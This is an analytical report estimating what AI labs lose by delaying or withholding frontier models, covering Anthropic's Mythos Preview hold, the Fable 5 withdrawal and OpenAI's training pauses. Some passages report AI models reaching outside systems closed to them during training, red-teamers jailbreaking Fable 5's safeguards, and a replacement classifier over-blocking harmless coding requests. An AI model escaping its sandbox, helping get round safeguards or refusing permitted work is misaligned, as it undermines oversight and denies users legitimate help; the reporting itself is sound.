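Lower prices explain about two fifths of the difference. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue, according to the prospectus as quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Claude Opus 5, and Kharazian attributed the slowdown in AI spending mainly to falling prices. Some of the price cuts may have been a response to competition. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the price companies actually paid per token had fallen 41% since March.

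SaaStr thinks summer vacations explain much less of the shortfall, which was about 8% of a quarter's revenue. It points out that AI spending fell about 20% for two weeks over Christmas, equal to only about 3% of a quarter's revenue. Ramp's data suggest a summer lull could explain more. Spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell 13% in August, then rose 11.7% in September. If those firms account for 80% of revenue, a 13% drop for one month costs about 3.5% of a quarter's revenue, or about two fifths of the shortfall. But the price cuts presumably caused part of that drop, and Ramp warns that its estimate for so few firms is volatile.

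Customers also had reasons to prefer other models. According to Сизов, Kharazian said in August that developers were increasingly choosing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and a regulatory requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that customers were using cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. GPT-6 Astra, one of the causes Mowshowitz named, came out in early September, so it can have affected only the last few weeks of the quarter. Anthropic's strongest models were also off the market for part of the spring and summer.

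A shortage of computing power may also have held sales down. In February, Ramp reported that every Claude plan had usage limits and that Anthropic was turning away business it couldn't serve. In the third quarter, Anthropic was still buying computing power under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term deals. Those contracts helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. But the shortage can't be the main explanation, because a lab with more demand than it can serve has little reason to cut prices.

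Anthropic did not lose customers overall. Its share on Ramp was almost 44% in July and 43.8% in September. In September, OpenAI gained 1.1 points and Anthropic gained a quarter of a point. OpenAI's gain was modest for a lab that had released two well-received model families since July. Both labs' token sales on Ramp grew slowly in October, by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic.

### What happens when a better model appears

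Use of a new model grows within weeks, but it is harder to tell where that use comes from. Fradkin compared two releases from February 2025. One mostly replaced the lab's own older model, and the other seemed to bring in new demand. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, and its use on OpenRouter, the marketplace Fradkin studied, rose quickly. Again, no rival's use clearly fell. The first version was free and limited how much each developer could use it, so this was a weak test of whether a strong rival can take use from other labs' models.

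Fradkin's charts could also understate switching by a good deal. Daily use on OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion in the three months he studied. A model whose use stays flat while the market grows fivefold loses most of its share, because new work goes to competitors even if existing customers stay. A lab that delays a model would lose sales in the same way, without a visible drop in use.

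OpenAI's economists studied the company's business customers between April and November 2026, when it released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that requests to the strongest models grew by a factor of 3.5 per active user, while requests of all kinds grew by a factor of 1.4, so the strongest models' share of requests grew by a factor of about 2.5. Much of the growth came from paying customers who upgraded from OpenAI's weaker models. A delay would have cost OpenAI the extra revenue from those upgrades, but much of the basic use would have continued on an older model.

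The study also compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. Use grew faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. But the correlation was only 0.34, so improvement on the test accounted for about an eighth of the differences in growth between departments.

Google is the best example of a lab that led on benchmarks without winning many business customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude on a coding benchmark in March 2025, and Gemini 3 outscored OpenAI's models that November, yet under 5% of Ramp's customers were paying Google in February 2026. Ramp wrote that month that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code and cheaper, but that Claude Code was selling faster than Anthropic could supply it. Ramp tentatively suggested that Anthropic had become "cool", helped by a backlash against OpenAI's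 agreement with the US Department of Defense. A stronger reason seems to be that Claude was popular early on with engineers, who then recommended it at work.

### Whether the first users stay

The most direct evidence that a lead can last comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's staff wrote it with people at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They grouped each model's users by the month they first used it and tracked how many were still active in later months.

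Most groups of new users shrank fast, but a few did not. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect. In their account, some companies have a task that no existing model can do. They build their software around the first model that can do it, and then have little reason to switch when a similar model arrives. Models that launched when others were already as good, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, never acquired a loyal group. If this is right, a lab that delays a model until a rival has matched it loses its one chance to win the most loyal customers.

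The retention figures are useful, but the explanation goes well beyond what they show. The researchers sorted a small sample of requests into broad categories, such as programming and roleplay, but they tracked retention by model, so their figures don't show that any particular task became possible for the first time. People who start in the first month may simply be heavier users who would have stayed with any good model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fits the theory poorly, because its most loyal users started in June, more than two months after developers could first use early versions of the model.

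Even the loyal groups lost 60% of their members in five months. If the same share of the remaining members left each month, half were gone after about 3.8 months. Some had probably moved to the same lab's next model or to a direct contract with the lab, so the share that left the lab was smaller. Users of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek sometimes came back after leaving, and several of its groups grew again after two or three months. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work.

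DeepSeek's falling share also shows how quickly a leader can lose ground. In late 2024 its models made up over half of the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By late 2025 no single model had more than 25%, and newcomers such as MiniMax had gone from no use to substantial use within three months.

### How long a lead lasts

Rolfes estimated that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but gave no calculation. Judging by recent releases, the half-life appears to be much shorter.

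| Model in front | What ended or weakened the lead | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.5 on a coding test in early June 2026 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | New models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, early September 2026 | about 2 months |

For the last row, The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) reported that all three companies and OpenAI released major models in the same week. The table is rough because it treats a new release as the end of the previous lead, although some new models were probably not better, and a lab can be ahead in coding while it is behind in something else. Still, it is hard to infer a lead of more than three months from these dates, and one to two months looks typical.

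A two-month release hold would therefore use up the whole lead of a typical model. The lab would then be selling a model level with its rivals' or slightly behind, and the model would add less revenue (L in the penalty formula) than if the lab had released it on time. Prices also fell 41% over the six months from March to September, or about 8% a month, so a model released two months late earns around 16% less per token. Token volume has been growing faster than prices have been falling, which offsets this for the market as a whole but not for a lab that is losing share.

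Anthropic's lead in business sales has lasted far longer than the lead of any of its models. Among businesses that use Ramp, it has been ahead since April 2026, through at least two OpenAI releases that many developers liked. In the week ending October 23, it received 60.5% of their token spending. Rolfes credits Claude Code. Companies have built it into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it takes longer than replacing a model.

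### What a month of lead has been worth

The third quarter of 2026 allows a rough estimate of the loss, because Anthropic went from a clear lead in coding to near parity. Assuming it would have added as much revenue as in the second quarter if it had kept its lead, it fell short by $1.44 billion. Price cuts accounted for $600 million of that, all of which would have been profit. The other $840 million would have carried serving costs, leaving about $710 million in profit at a gross margin of 85%. If losing the lead caused the whole shortfall, it cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in profit over three months, or $440 million a month. If the price cuts would have happened anyway, the cost was about $240 million a month. The loss was therefore between 4% and 8% of monthly revenue, or less if summer vacations caused part of the shortfall.

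These numbers depend on the assumption about what Anthropic would otherwise have earned. If revenue had kept growing by 144% a quarter, it would have reached $28 billion, and the shortfall would be over $11 billion instead of $1.44 billion. That growth rate seems far too optimistic, since the company struggled to find enough computing power for the growth it did have. But an executive who had just seen revenue more than double in three months might well have budgeted for something in between, and would have seen the quarter as a much bigger loss.

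A delay that pushes back everything a lab does, as a long training pause might, costs more. In the second quarter, Anthropic's monthly revenue was rising by about $760 million a month. If all of that growth had come a month later, Anthropic would have earned $760 million less in each following month until it caught up, or $9.1 billion less over a year if it never did. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the growth depended on new models. Some of it came from companies that were just starting to use AI agents and would have bought whatever was available.

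### Losing customers and winning them back

When customers can switch easily, a lab loses more during a delay, especially because the biggest spenders are the most able to switch. Easy switching also helps the lab win back sales after release. How much it helps depends on h in the penalty formula, the time it takes for the missing sales to halve.

Two of the figures above give a rough range for h. If customers leave a rival's model as fast as the most loyal groups on OpenRouter did, h is at most about 3.8 months. If a lab can win customers back only when they cancel a rival's subscription, and 4% cancel each month, h is about 17 months. In the earlier invented example, a model would have earned $100 million a month after serving costs, the lab delays it for two months, and half the sales are missing on release day. The penalty is then at most about $470 million with the shorter h and about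 $1.4 billion with the longer one. Neither estimate accounts for customers who leave the rival for a third lab.

The lower figure is closer to how large business customers behave. Most of them pay both labs, so they can return without cancelling anything. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this. In April it fell behind Anthropic among businesses on Ramp, in July it released GPT-5.6, and by August it was growing faster than Anthropic. Anthropic's rise is stronger evidence, because it had under 1% of these businesses in mid-2023, when OpenAI had a famous product and a head start of months.

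But a good new model only partly reversed OpenAI's losses. By October the company was still four points behind in customers and much further behind in spending. A lab that delays a model by one or two months can probably still keep or win back most of its customers. If the delay is long enough for a rival's coding tool to become part of its customers' work, the lab could need a better tool as well as a better model.

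New kinds of product have given late labs their best chances to win customers. Okta, which manages employees' logins for large companies, divides business AI since June 2022 into three periods, each of which changed how companies win market share. In the first, GitHub's Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code, had no rivals and took an early lead among developers. The second began with ChatGPT in November 2022. Customer service may be the next chance for late labs. It made up 13.3% of the spending Ramp could classify in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects customer service buyers to prefer fast, cheap models, so a lab that held back its most powerful model would lose little of their business.

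Customers also have more alternatives than they did a year ago. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, grew from about 4% of Ramp's businesses to 6.3% in October alone. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reported that cheap models from Chinese labs had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. But in October, Kharazian (2026) warned in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheaper models in general threatened both labs' revenue growth. Price alone has not led many customers to switch so far. Across models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, although comparing different models is a poor way to measure how customers respond to a price cut on one of them.

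## Anthropic's strongest models off the market, April to July 2026

In 2026 Anthropic's best model was off general sale twice within three months. From April 7 to June 9 the company chose not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at breaking into software. It then sold a public version, Fable 5, for three days before a US government order led it to switch Fable 5 off from June 12 to July 1. Anthropic had paying customers it could lose during both periods, unlike in 2022.

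### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview along with Project Glasswing, a program that let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human guidance. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

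Unlike in 2022, Anthropic had a warning sign about its own model. It wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped eventually to sell models of the same class widely, but first it needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming model from its less powerful Opus line.

Eleven companies and organizations joined at the launch, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later extended it to about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens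 and $125 per million output tokens. At April's rate of sales, $100 million was slightly more than one day's revenue.

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5, the public version, had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. In the month before the launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

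The hold lasted nine weeks from the announcement. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when it was announced, so the model was ready earlier, but Anthropic did not yet have a version it considered safe to sell.

### Revenue and fundraising during the hold

Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose steeply while the model was off the market. The April figures below come from Nolan's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026), and the May figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

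| | Early April 2026 | Late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $30 billion | $47 billion |
| Valuation | about $380 billion | $965 billion |

The May valuation came from a funding round in which Anthropic raised $65 billion. Revenue for the second quarter was more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the first, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic also rose in May, by 2.5 percentage points to 41%, according to AI Directory.

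Judging by Fable 5's later sales, the hold cost Anthropic fairly little revenue. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reported in August that Fable had leveled off at about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools among the 70,000 companies in Ramp's data. If Anthropic's annualized revenue averaged $38.5 billion over the nine weeks of the hold, it took in about $6.6 billion, and 11% of that is about $730 million. Customers would have done much of the same work on Opus at half Fable's price, and deducting that Opus revenue leaves about $365 million. A general release in April might therefore have added 3% to 6% to the quarter's revenue.

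The estimate could be off in either direction. By August Fable had to compete with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described as nearly as good at half the cost, while Mythos Preview would have had no similar competitor in April. But Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable, and many companies that found Fable too expensive would be unlikely to have paid that.

### A long lead and a shortage of machines

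Anthropic could wait partly because no rival had caught up. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tasks. Two months later, *Behold Mythos!* still gave Mythos 5 the top scores in agentic coding and cybersecurity. This lead was unusually long, and a typical lead of one to two months would have ended during the hold.

Still, ordinary customers couldn't use Mythos Preview, a very expensive model, so its scores gave them no reason to stay. They were paying for Opus, which Anthropic kept improving. On April 7 its best model on general sale was Opus 4.6. By June it had released Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Opus 4.8 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a coding test. A customer comparing what each lab had on sale that spring would have seen no gap at Anthropic.

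Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to sell Mythos Preview widely. Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the cybersecurity startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared the company's worries about misuse but thought it "likely that they simply do not have the GPU and other compute resources" to serve the model at scale. Anthropic had been turning business away since at least February. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) lists a reported contract to buy computing power from xAI, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, about a third of Anthropic's revenue in May.

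With every machine busy, the cost of the hold depends on how much computing power Mythos Preview needed. Its price was about five times that of Opus. If it also needed five times the computing power per token, each machine would have earned the same running either model, and Anthropic would have lost no revenue by holding Mythos back. If it needed only two and a half times as much, each machine would have earned twice as much running Mythos. Anthropic had not disclosed the model's size, so outsiders could only guess how much computing power it needed.

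Some of Anthropic's later decisions fit a shortage of computing capacity. It sold Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% below Mythos Preview, which suggests that it had found a cheaper way to run a model of this class. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers spend no more than half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to buy credits. A company with spare capacity would have had less reason to reduce running costs or ration the model, though it might also ration a new model simply to charge more for it.

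The shortage of machines and the new Opus models probably explain most of why Anthropic suffered less damage than expected. Mythos's lead also helped, because rivals had nothing better to sell in the meantime.

### Publicity and Gary Marcus's criticism

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was good brand-building and that its approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Those officers help choose their companies' AI suppliers.

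After Fable 5's launch, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made a harsher version of this point in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he summed up the strategy as "Scare, hype, release". In 2019 OpenAI had at first withheld the model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later of Anthropic, were among those behind that announcement. Marcus argued that they had been repeating the routine for seven years. He noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement, and that the company found the model safe enough to sell just as businesses were starting to limit their AI budgets.

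Much of the evidence on the danger goes against him. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that cybersecurity experts were alarmed in April. By June, according to InfoQ (2026), the model had found 23,019 software issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. The count doesn't show how many of these an attacker could have used, but the flaws that Anthropic described in April were real, and maintainers had already fixed them. Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery accepted in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the model was probably better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that the cautious rollout was justified.

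Marcus's complaint about the guardrails is stronger. Anthropic did not put the unguarded model on general sale in June, but Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that within a few hours his team had developed a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and had extended it over two more days of testing. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, reported that Davies described "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

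It is hard to estimate how much the publicity was worth. Anthropic's valuation rose to two and a half times its April level, but its business had been growing just as fast. The valuation rose from about 13 times annualized revenue in April to about 21 times in May, but the April multiple is misleadingly low because the $380 billion valuation probably did not yet reflect the surge in revenue in March. Measured against February's annualized revenue of $14 billion, $380 billion is 27 times. Investors could have justified $965 billion without a frightening model, although Mythos may well have helped persuade them that the growth would continue.

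The publicity probably also hurt Anthropic, because its warnings about Mythos made officials quicker to act against Fable 5. After the government shut Fable 5 down, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", you should expect a government to believe it (Fortune, 2026). If the warnings did speed up the shutdown, that harm is part of what Anthropic lost through the hold.

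### The order of June 12

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, abroad or in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers could still use all its other models.

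The government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Wheatley cites. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it and that he had declined. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one attack Amazon's researchers had demonstrated.

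The withdrawal is a better test than the Mythos hold of how much a lab loses when a model is off the market, because Anthropic did not choose the timing. The June order stopped sales in launch week, when customers were most eager, and Anthropic would have preferred to keep selling. The test is still imperfect. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic could have avoided the order by giving way, and it may have refused partly because it thought the risk to its business was small.

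Unlike an ordinary delay, the withdrawal took away a product that customers had begun using, which annoys them more than never offering it. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built anything important on it.

### The cost of 19 days

Anthropic's annualized revenue before the order was $47 billion, so 19 days of revenue at that rate would be about $2.4 billion. The loss must be much smaller, since customers could still buy everything except the two withdrawn models.

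| Assumption | Revenue lost in 19 days |
|---|---|
| Every Anthropic customer stops paying | about $2.4 billion |
| Anthropic loses 11% of its sales, Fable's later share of business spending | about $270 million |
| The same, but customers do that work on Opus at half the price | about $135 million |

The last two rows use a share from August, and Fable might briefly have taken a larger one at launch. Doubling it to 22% would double both figures. But Fable was free until June 22 for subscribers on most plans, as The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reported, so the paid Fable sales Anthropic lost in the first ten days of the withdrawal were mainly sales to customers who pay by use. Ramp's July figures, relayed by Willison, also suggest a lower share, since Fable came third that month among Anthropic's models, behind Opus 4.8 with 28% of spending and Sonnet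 4.6 with 8.3%.

Anthropic's revenue figures allow a rough check. Annualized revenue of $30 billion, $47 billion and $65 billion is $2.5 billion, $3.9 billion and $5.4 billion a month. If these are the revenues for March, May and July, and April's was halfway between March's and May's, June's must have been about $4.4 billion to match the quarter's total. Steady growth from May to July would have put June's at about $4.7 billion. The shortfall of about $250 million is close to the table's middle row, but this is partly luck, since there would be no shortfall if April's revenue was $250 million lower than assumed.

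Anthropic probably did lose revenue. Hammond reported that its revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's restrictions, and had since rebounded. He gave no figure, but slower growth is consistent with the estimated loss of $135 million to $270 million, which would be between 1% and 2% of the quarter's revenue.

Anthropic's second-quarter sales also beat its forecast by more than $600 million. In May, before the order, it had told investors that sales could reach at least $10.9 billion, according to Kwok in *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story*. A company about to sell shares usually sets a forecast it is sure to beat, so this is weak evidence that the withdrawal cost Anthropic little. It does show that losing its newest model for the last 18 days of the quarter did not stop Anthropic from meeting its forecast.

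Some of the losses from being off the market don't appear in June's revenue. To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is most of what Anthropic's best customers do. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable was therefore less useful for as long as that classifier stayed in place, and this may have lost Anthropic more sales than the 19 days off the market did.

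Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement in exchange for this promise and commitments to report malicious activity and help develop standards. Testing need not delay a release if it starts early enough, but a dispute over the results now could.

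### What investors learned

Anthropic's October prospectus mentioned the episode as a risk, warning that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The report also quotes a warning of "material revenue losses", but that refers to actions in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters reported no estimate from Anthropic of what the June withdrawal had cost.

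A company has a legal duty to tell prospective shareholders about large losses. Anthropic described June in terms of its reputation and what might happen next, but mentioned material revenue losses in connection with the Pentagon. This suggests that the sales it missed in June were small by its standards. However, lawyers write these warnings to cover every possibility, so the wording may not mean much.

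Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June, so an event study is impossible, but forecasts from the company FutureSearch are a rough substitute. In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the central forecasts of Anthropic's revenue and valuation hardly changed after the order, but the pessimistic end of the range fell. The market value that Anthropic had a 90% chance of exceeding fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a share sale by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After the controls ended on June 30, FutureSearch estimated that between half and three quarters of the damage at the pessimistic end had disappeared.

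These forecasts reflect one forecaster's judgment, and they were too cautious about revenue. They put annualized revenue at $93 billion in May 2027, but it had already reached $65 billion by July 2026. Still, the pattern is sensible. Investors worried by the order in June would have cared less about losing three weeks of Fable sales than about the government being able to block the company's best product at a few hours' notice. A voluntary three-week delay doesn't create that worry, so the withdrawal probably looked worse to investors than such a delay would have.

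### What rivals gained

Rivals gained very little while Fable was offline. The share of businesses on Ramp paying Anthropic rose from 41% in May to 43.5% in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives the July share and a gain of 1.1 points that month, which puts June at about 42.4%. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* reports that OpenAI gained only 0.23 points in July. Companies did not cancel their Anthropic contracts over the order, and new customers kept signing up.

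Ramp's count misses any work that companies moved to OpenAI while still paying Anthropic, and spending data hint that some companies did this. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on payments made with Slash's cards, found that Anthropic "retook the lead from OpenAI" in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead in June, the month of the order. But OpenAI may have been ahead in May as well, and the two companies were close enough that a small shift could change which one led.

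OpenAI's revenue shows no large gain from the withdrawal. Hammond reported in late August that its annualized revenue was over $40 billion, up 35% since the start of July. That implies about $30 billion at the end of June, which is within PitchBook's estimate of $25 billion to $33 billion for the start of June. If customers had moved to OpenAI in large numbers during the withdrawal, its revenue should have jumped in June, but the jump came in July and August, after it released GPT-5.6.

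One reason is that companies that lost Fable because of the order could switch to Opus 4.8 and stay with Anthropic. Opus 4.8 was about as good as anything OpenAI was selling to the public at the time. A lab whose second-best model was a generation behind would have lost much more. Releasing often therefore reduces the loss from delaying any single model.

Governments abroad took the order more seriously than businesses did. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said countries would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify, according to Asianet Newsable, and the European Union drew a similar lesson. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift toward domestic models, but that Europe had no real alternative of its own. Any such loss would take years to develop, because building a frontier lab takes much longer than 19 days, and it would affect OpenAI and Google as well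 as Anthropic.

### Fable's slow start after July 1

At first sight, Fable's performance after its return suggests a lasting loss of share. Customers took it up more slowly than Anthropic's earlier top models. Opus 5, released in late July, overtook it in business spending within a month. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July, short of the $80 billion that the most optimistic investors had projected.

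Analysts and investors mostly blamed the price. Miles Clements, a partner at the Anthropic investor Accel, told Hammond that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". Fortune (2026) took the stalled share as a sign that companies no longer switch automatically to the newest model. Hammond's sources said that by August political uncertainty had become a secondary factor in customers' choices. If that is right, the 19 days had hardly any lasting effect on Fable's sales, which would have been modest even if the launch had gone undisturbed.

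The rule that Anthropic keep Fable users' data for 30 days also put some customers off. Kharazian attributed the rule to the Trump administration, but in its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described it as the company's own policy from the launch, adopted to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that it "carries real costs for us with customers". If Anthropic's account is correct, those lost sales resulted from a safety measure on a model already on sale, rather than from a delay. Outsiders who see only that Fable sold poorly could easily attribute them to the delay.

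### GPT-5.6's limited first release

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready while Fable was offline, but it could not take full advantage because the US government asked it to limit the initial release. On June 26 OpenAI said it would first offer a preview to selected partners approved by the government, then release the model more widely in the coming weeks. Fortune (2026) described the company as acting under pressure. Also on June 26, the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again.

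This makes the June withdrawal a poor guide to what a lab would lose by delaying a model while its rivals did not. For most of the 19 days, Anthropic's closest rival had no new model to sell, and when it did have one, the same government slowed its release. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 13, Anthropic would have been without its best model while customers were trying a strong new competitor. The revenue OpenAI gained later in the summer suggests that this would have hurt Anthropic.

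That revenue also puts an upper limit on what the limited release cost OpenAI. Its annualized revenue rose by about $10 billion between the end of June and late August. If GPT-5.6 caused the entire rise, each week of delay cost about $200 million in sales. The general release came in July, so the delay lasted at most a few weeks, and the loss is unlikely to exceed $1 billion. This estimate is high because part of the rise would have happened without the new model, and some of the approved partners were presumably paying for the preview.

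OpenAI's customers don't seem to have held the delay against it. Its business grew faster in the two months after the limited release than it had earlier in the year, when it was free to launch at will. The company had also seen what happened to a rival that launched first and argued with the government afterward. Ten days before the preview, Fortune's analyst predicted that OpenAI would hesitate to ship its next model for fear of a similar order. If the government might force a lab to withdraw a model, the sales the lab gives up by waiting a few weeks for approval may be ones it would have lost anyway.

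## OpenAI's training pauses and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. It spent the seven months in between testing and adjusting the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. OpenAI reported that this safety work took six months in its launch announcement and eight months in GPT-4's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

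OpenAI lost very little by waiting, because no other company was selling a model as good. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4 and Google opened Bard a week later, but both were weaker, and rivals needed roughly another year to match GPT-4. During the wait, OpenAI had ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, and Microsoft's new Bing used GPT-4 for about five weeks before the official launch. When GPT-4 launched, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it capped the number of messages paying subscribers could send.

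According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI asked forecasters how to reduce the risk that the model would speed up a race between labs, and they predicted that delaying its release another six months would help. OpenAI released it anyway. GPT-4 would still have been the strongest model on the market in September 2023, so OpenAI could have waited and kept its technical lead, but it would have lost six months of GPT-4 subscription income.

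Between August and October 2026, OpenAI delayed one release, paused training twice and dropped a model it had planned to sell. A new model now typically leads for one or two months, so a lab that waits seven months will find its model out of date.

### Two pauses in two months

During research in July and again in September, OpenAI's models reached outside systems that should have been closed to them. Each time, the company paused part of its training while it tightened security.

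OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, which the company announced on August 18. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. Right after the July incident, OpenAI had also stopped running its strongest models on research machines for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume.

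OpenAI's two-week training pause had ended by the time the company announced it, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving a model called Astra were also waiting for more secure machines. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Separately, on August 7 OpenAI saw internal test results for Astra so strong that it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI slowed work on Astra and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't know exactly how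 long the delay was. But GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3, so the delay after August 7 was at most about four weeks.

The second pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public learned of the restart on October 24, when Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For most of October, customers therefore had reason to think that training was still paused. If a training pause alone could drive customers away, we would expect them to have left that month.

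| 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Slows work on Astra | |
| August 12 | | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| August 18 | Announces a two-week pause in some training | |
| Early September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Google and Meta release new models |
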